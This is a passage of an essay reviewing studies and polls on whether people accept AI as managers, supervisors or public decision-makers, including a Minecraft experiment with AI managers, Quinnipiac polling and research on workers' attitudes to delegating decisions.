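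The players who kept control may have been acting sensibly. Much of the benefit of delegating went to other people, since players who traded without the AI's help gained 21.6 per cent more when others used it. There was weaker evidence that delegating players gained anything themselves. A player could therefore keep control without obviously losing much, while the group lost out. Managers could likewise each keep decisions that their firm would do better to delegate.

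### A factory in Minecraft

Wanting to keep making one's own decisions is different from not wanting a machine as a boss. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, built a workplace in the video game Minecraft and put working AI managers in charge of some of it. They recruited 382 people who already played the game. Each tried three times to make an iron pickaxe within ten minutes, while a manager's character watched. After each attempt the manager rated them as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, for which they earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents.

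The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four kinds of manager. The human managers were participants who had played very well in training. One AI manager applied human-defined rules based on how quickly the worker progressed towards the pickaxe. Another had learned from crowdworkers' assessments of recorded games.

| Manager | Workers rated advanced | Average pay per round | Fairness and motivation, compared with a human manager |
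|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 29 cents | – |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 31% | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| Rule-based AI | 1% | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| AI trained on assessments | 1% | 11 cents | Both lower |

The rule-based AI paid about 40 per cent less than human managers, but its workers thought it just as fair and showed no detectable loss of motivation, though the study could not rule out a small one. Under human managers, workers' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether the rating matched their own opinion of their skill, but it depended on this much less under the AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to feel disrespected by a low rating from a machine, and warn that employers could use this for "silent exploitation".

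Another, less alarming explanation for the results is that the rule-based AI gave many workers roughly the rating they would have given themselves. Before they started, 61 per cent of workers rated themselves intermediate and 31 per cent advanced, and the AI rated 88 per cent of attempts intermediate. The human managers rated workers more highly than the workers rated themselves. Each worker had only one kind of manager and couldn't talk to the other workers, so those managed by the AI had no easy way to find out that a human would have paid them more, though in a real warehouse they would probably soon hear about it.

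Dong and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their workers were mostly young men, the job lasted about 40 minutes, and nobody could organise a protest or speak to the manager. The second AI, which paid about 60 per cent less than the human managers, did lower workers' motivation and sense of fairness. The researchers can't tell whether the cause was the larger pay cut or the different way it judged people.

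### Why other studies find resistance

Polling suggests that most Americans would not accept an AI manager. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 US adults whether they would take a job in which their direct supervisor was an AI program that assigned tasks and set schedules. According to ARY News' *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll* (2026), 15 per cent were willing and 80 per cent were not. HCAMag's *Workers Are Using A.I. They Don't Trust* reports that the answers were similar across generations, incomes and types of job.

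Some experiments have found resistance too. In 2024 Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek reported that people coming up with ideas performed worse and complained more when they thought an algorithm, rather than a person, was monitoring them. But according to an abstract from the American Accounting Association (2026), people submitted more and better ideas when an AI evaluated them.

The type of decision probably explains some of the disagreement. In 2018 Min Kyung Lee asked people to imagine managers' decisions made by either a person or an algorithm. They thought the two equally fair at assigning work and setting schedules, but thought the algorithm less fair at hiring and evaluating performance. A field experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba supports the finding about assigning work. Bing Bai and colleagues had a machine give some workers their lists of items to pick, and had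 a person give other workers theirs. The same rule produced both sets of lists, but workers who got theirs from the machine thought the assignments fairer and picked about 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently. Workers may have suspected the person of having favourites.

The stakes were also lower in these experiments with AI managers. Nobody in them could lose their livelihood over a bad rating, as the Amazon driver Normandin did because of the software's ratings. In Cui and Yasseri (2026), *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, 556 people solved a puzzle in teams of three, and a human or AI manager supposedly chose the best player for a £0.50 award. They had no strong preference for either kind of manager beforehand. Afterwards, the winners thought well of their manager and the losers did not, whether the manager was human or AI, perhaps because people care mostly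 about whether they got the money when only 50 pence is at stake.

The studies also differ in that Dong and colleagues measured how people felt about a manager they had, while Quinnipiac asked about one that most people had to imagine. Someone imagining an AI supervisor may picture having nobody to appeal to when a child is ill, although an employer could provide someone. The poll also didn't mention pay or describe the human alternative. One worker at Andon Market found the job the easiest he had ever had, which most people would not expect with an AI boss. So the 80 per cent figure is good evidence that people dislike the idea, but it doesn't reliably show how many would refuse the job.

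### People in charge of public decisions

People can't resign from a court or a tax office, so they have more reason to care who runs it. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that most Americans would give AI some role in detecting fraud in benefit claims, while most wanted it to have none in deciding how to govern the country. But in a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51 per cent of Europeans supported giving an algorithm some seats in parliament, with a majority in favour in Spain and against in Britain. Many supporters may have been expressing an opinion of their politicians more than of algorithms.

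The best-known experiments on this subject predate today's language models. In 2018 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in which people were averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. The aversion remained even when the decision turned out well. It seemed to come partly from a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. People were more accepting if the machine only gave advice or if they thought it more expert, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

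Later work has narrowed this finding more than overturned it. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated moral advice from the language model GPT-4o slightly higher than advice from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". This fits with Bigman and Gray's result about advice, and doesn't show that people would let the model pass sentence. The objection to machine decisions may also be strongest among a minority of people. In two studies covering four uses of AI, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants did not oppose using it, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial.

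### Whether the preference is really a doubt about AI

A preference for human decision-makers is an independent reason to keep people in charge only if some of it would remain once doubts about AI's reliability and accountability had gone. If a packer objects to an AI supervisor only because he expects it to make mistakes, counting his preference alongside the argument that AI is unreliable would count the same reason twice. The same goes for someone who wants a human judge only because a human can be held to account.

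Much of the opposition to AI does seem to depend on such doubts. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?*, had Americans judge 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability) accounted for over 90 per cent of the differences in how acceptable people found them. Only unnaturalness looks like an objection that could remain if AI became safe, useful, honest and properly supervised. However, people may call something risky because they already dislike it, so these correlations can't show which judgement came first. In the *What to Delegate* survey, trust in the AI to do the task was also strongly associated with how much people wanted to delegate, while worries about privacy made no independent difference.

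A stronger test is to tell people that the AI performs well and see who still objects. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes how Simon Friis and James Riley did this with 2,357 US adults. Participants rated a sample of 940 occupations twice, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. They supported automating 30 per cent of occupations in the first case and 58 per cent in the second. They still objected for a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, because they thought it was wrong to use AI there at all. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that 94 to 96 per cent of people accepted AI as a support for human work.

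The jobs that stayed off limits mostly involve care or spiritual guidance. A purchasing manager's approvals have little in common with that work, though a supervisor telling someone he is losing his job may have more. We can't assume that people object on principle to AI in all of the 42 per cent of occupations where it still lacked support, because some may not have believed in the AI they were asked to imagine. Friis and Riley also changed quality and price together, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed.

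The Quinnipiac poll also asked people who should read their medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good* reports that 81 per cent wanted both the AI and a human to read them, and only 3 per cent would rely on the AI alone. This probably isn't evidence of a deeper preference, because the question didn't say whether the AI alone was more accurate than the AI and a human together. Most people would assume that two readers catch more than one does. Experiments suggest that this is often wrong when the AI is the better reader, and people who learned that might answer differently.

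The experiments on AI managers also suggest that a manager's competence affects how people rate it, though less than whether its decision favours them. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports a text-based experiment with 1,157 people, in which some AI managers were described as strong problem-solvers and others as hesitant. People who didn't get an award judged the capable manager less harshly, but whether people got the award affected their ratings much more.

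People seem to want human bosses and officials mostly because of doubts that better AI and clearer accountability could resolve, apart from a few kinds of work and a minority of firm opponents. The wish to make one's own decisions is the clearest preference independent of these doubts, because Freundt and colleagues found it even where the choice made almost no difference to the outcome. But it is mainly a reason to let people run their own affairs, and only a weak reason to make employees wait for a manager who enjoys approving their holidays.

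### Price and familiarity

If people value deciding at only about 5 per cent, fairly small improvements in AI should outweigh it. A buyer spending her own money would keep control of a £1,000 order if software's choice would be worth £30 more than hers, but hand it over if the difference were £100. But a manager usually spends the firm's money, so she enjoys deciding while the firm bears the loss. She may keep her decisions for much longer than the people in the experiments did, until the firm takes them away.

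Some people who dislike the idea of an AI supervisor would still accept one for enough pay or flexibility, but the poll can't show how much it would take. People who tell a pollster that they would never work for a program may already get their shifts from one, since many American firms use such tools. Many drivers accept jobs from an app because it pays and lets them choose their hours. They may not be happy with the arrangement, though, since they may have had no better offer.

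Familiarity seems to make people more willing to use AI, but no more willing to work under it. In the *What to Delegate* survey, people who had already used AI for a task wanted to delegate more of it, though they may have used it because they already liked the idea. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval more often than new users do. Yet Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans are using AI more while their opinion of it gets worse. Members of Gen Z, who use it the most fluently, were as unwilling as everyone else to have an AI supervisor, at 82 per cent.

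### When managers and workers want different things

An employer normally chooses who or what supervises its staff, so the staff's preferences affect that choice only if ignoring them harms the employer. Workers can leave, bargain through a union or quietly stop cooperating. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) suggests that many already do the last, including 44 per cent of Gen Z workers. Some refuse to use the company's tools, and a few deliberately produce poor work to make AI look ineffective. But the figure also includes people who put company information into unapproved AI tools, which doesn't show that they reject AI. Among those who admitted to sabotage, 30 per cent said their main reason was fear of losing their job to AI, which having a human supervisor would do little to relieve.

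Workers may care more about being able to influence a decision than about who makes it. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of research on dividing decisions between people and AI, describes a study of factories that used AI. Workers' sense that they could influence the AI's decisions was the strongest predictor of their wellbeing and of whether they kept using the tools. The review calls the evidence thin, and being happier may make workers feel more influential, rather than the reverse. If the finding holds up, an employer could do more for its staff by letting them correct a rota made by software than by having a manager sign it off.

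A manager may also want to keep assigning work when the staff would prefer that a machine did it, as the Alibaba pickers apparently did. Dong and colleagues cite several studies in which people valued AI's impartiality, particularly when they expected a human manager to be biased against them. A worker whose supervisor has passed them over for years has good reason to prefer the software, and a law that always requires a human decision overrides that preference.

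For decisions about one person, such as a warning or a refused loan, a right to ask for a human would work better than requiring a human for everyone. It would suit both those who want a person to decide and those willing to accept the machine's answer, provided that asking for a person didn't count against anyone. An individual right can't work for a ward's rota, because all the staff have to follow the same one. They would have to decide together whether to ask for a human, for example through a union.
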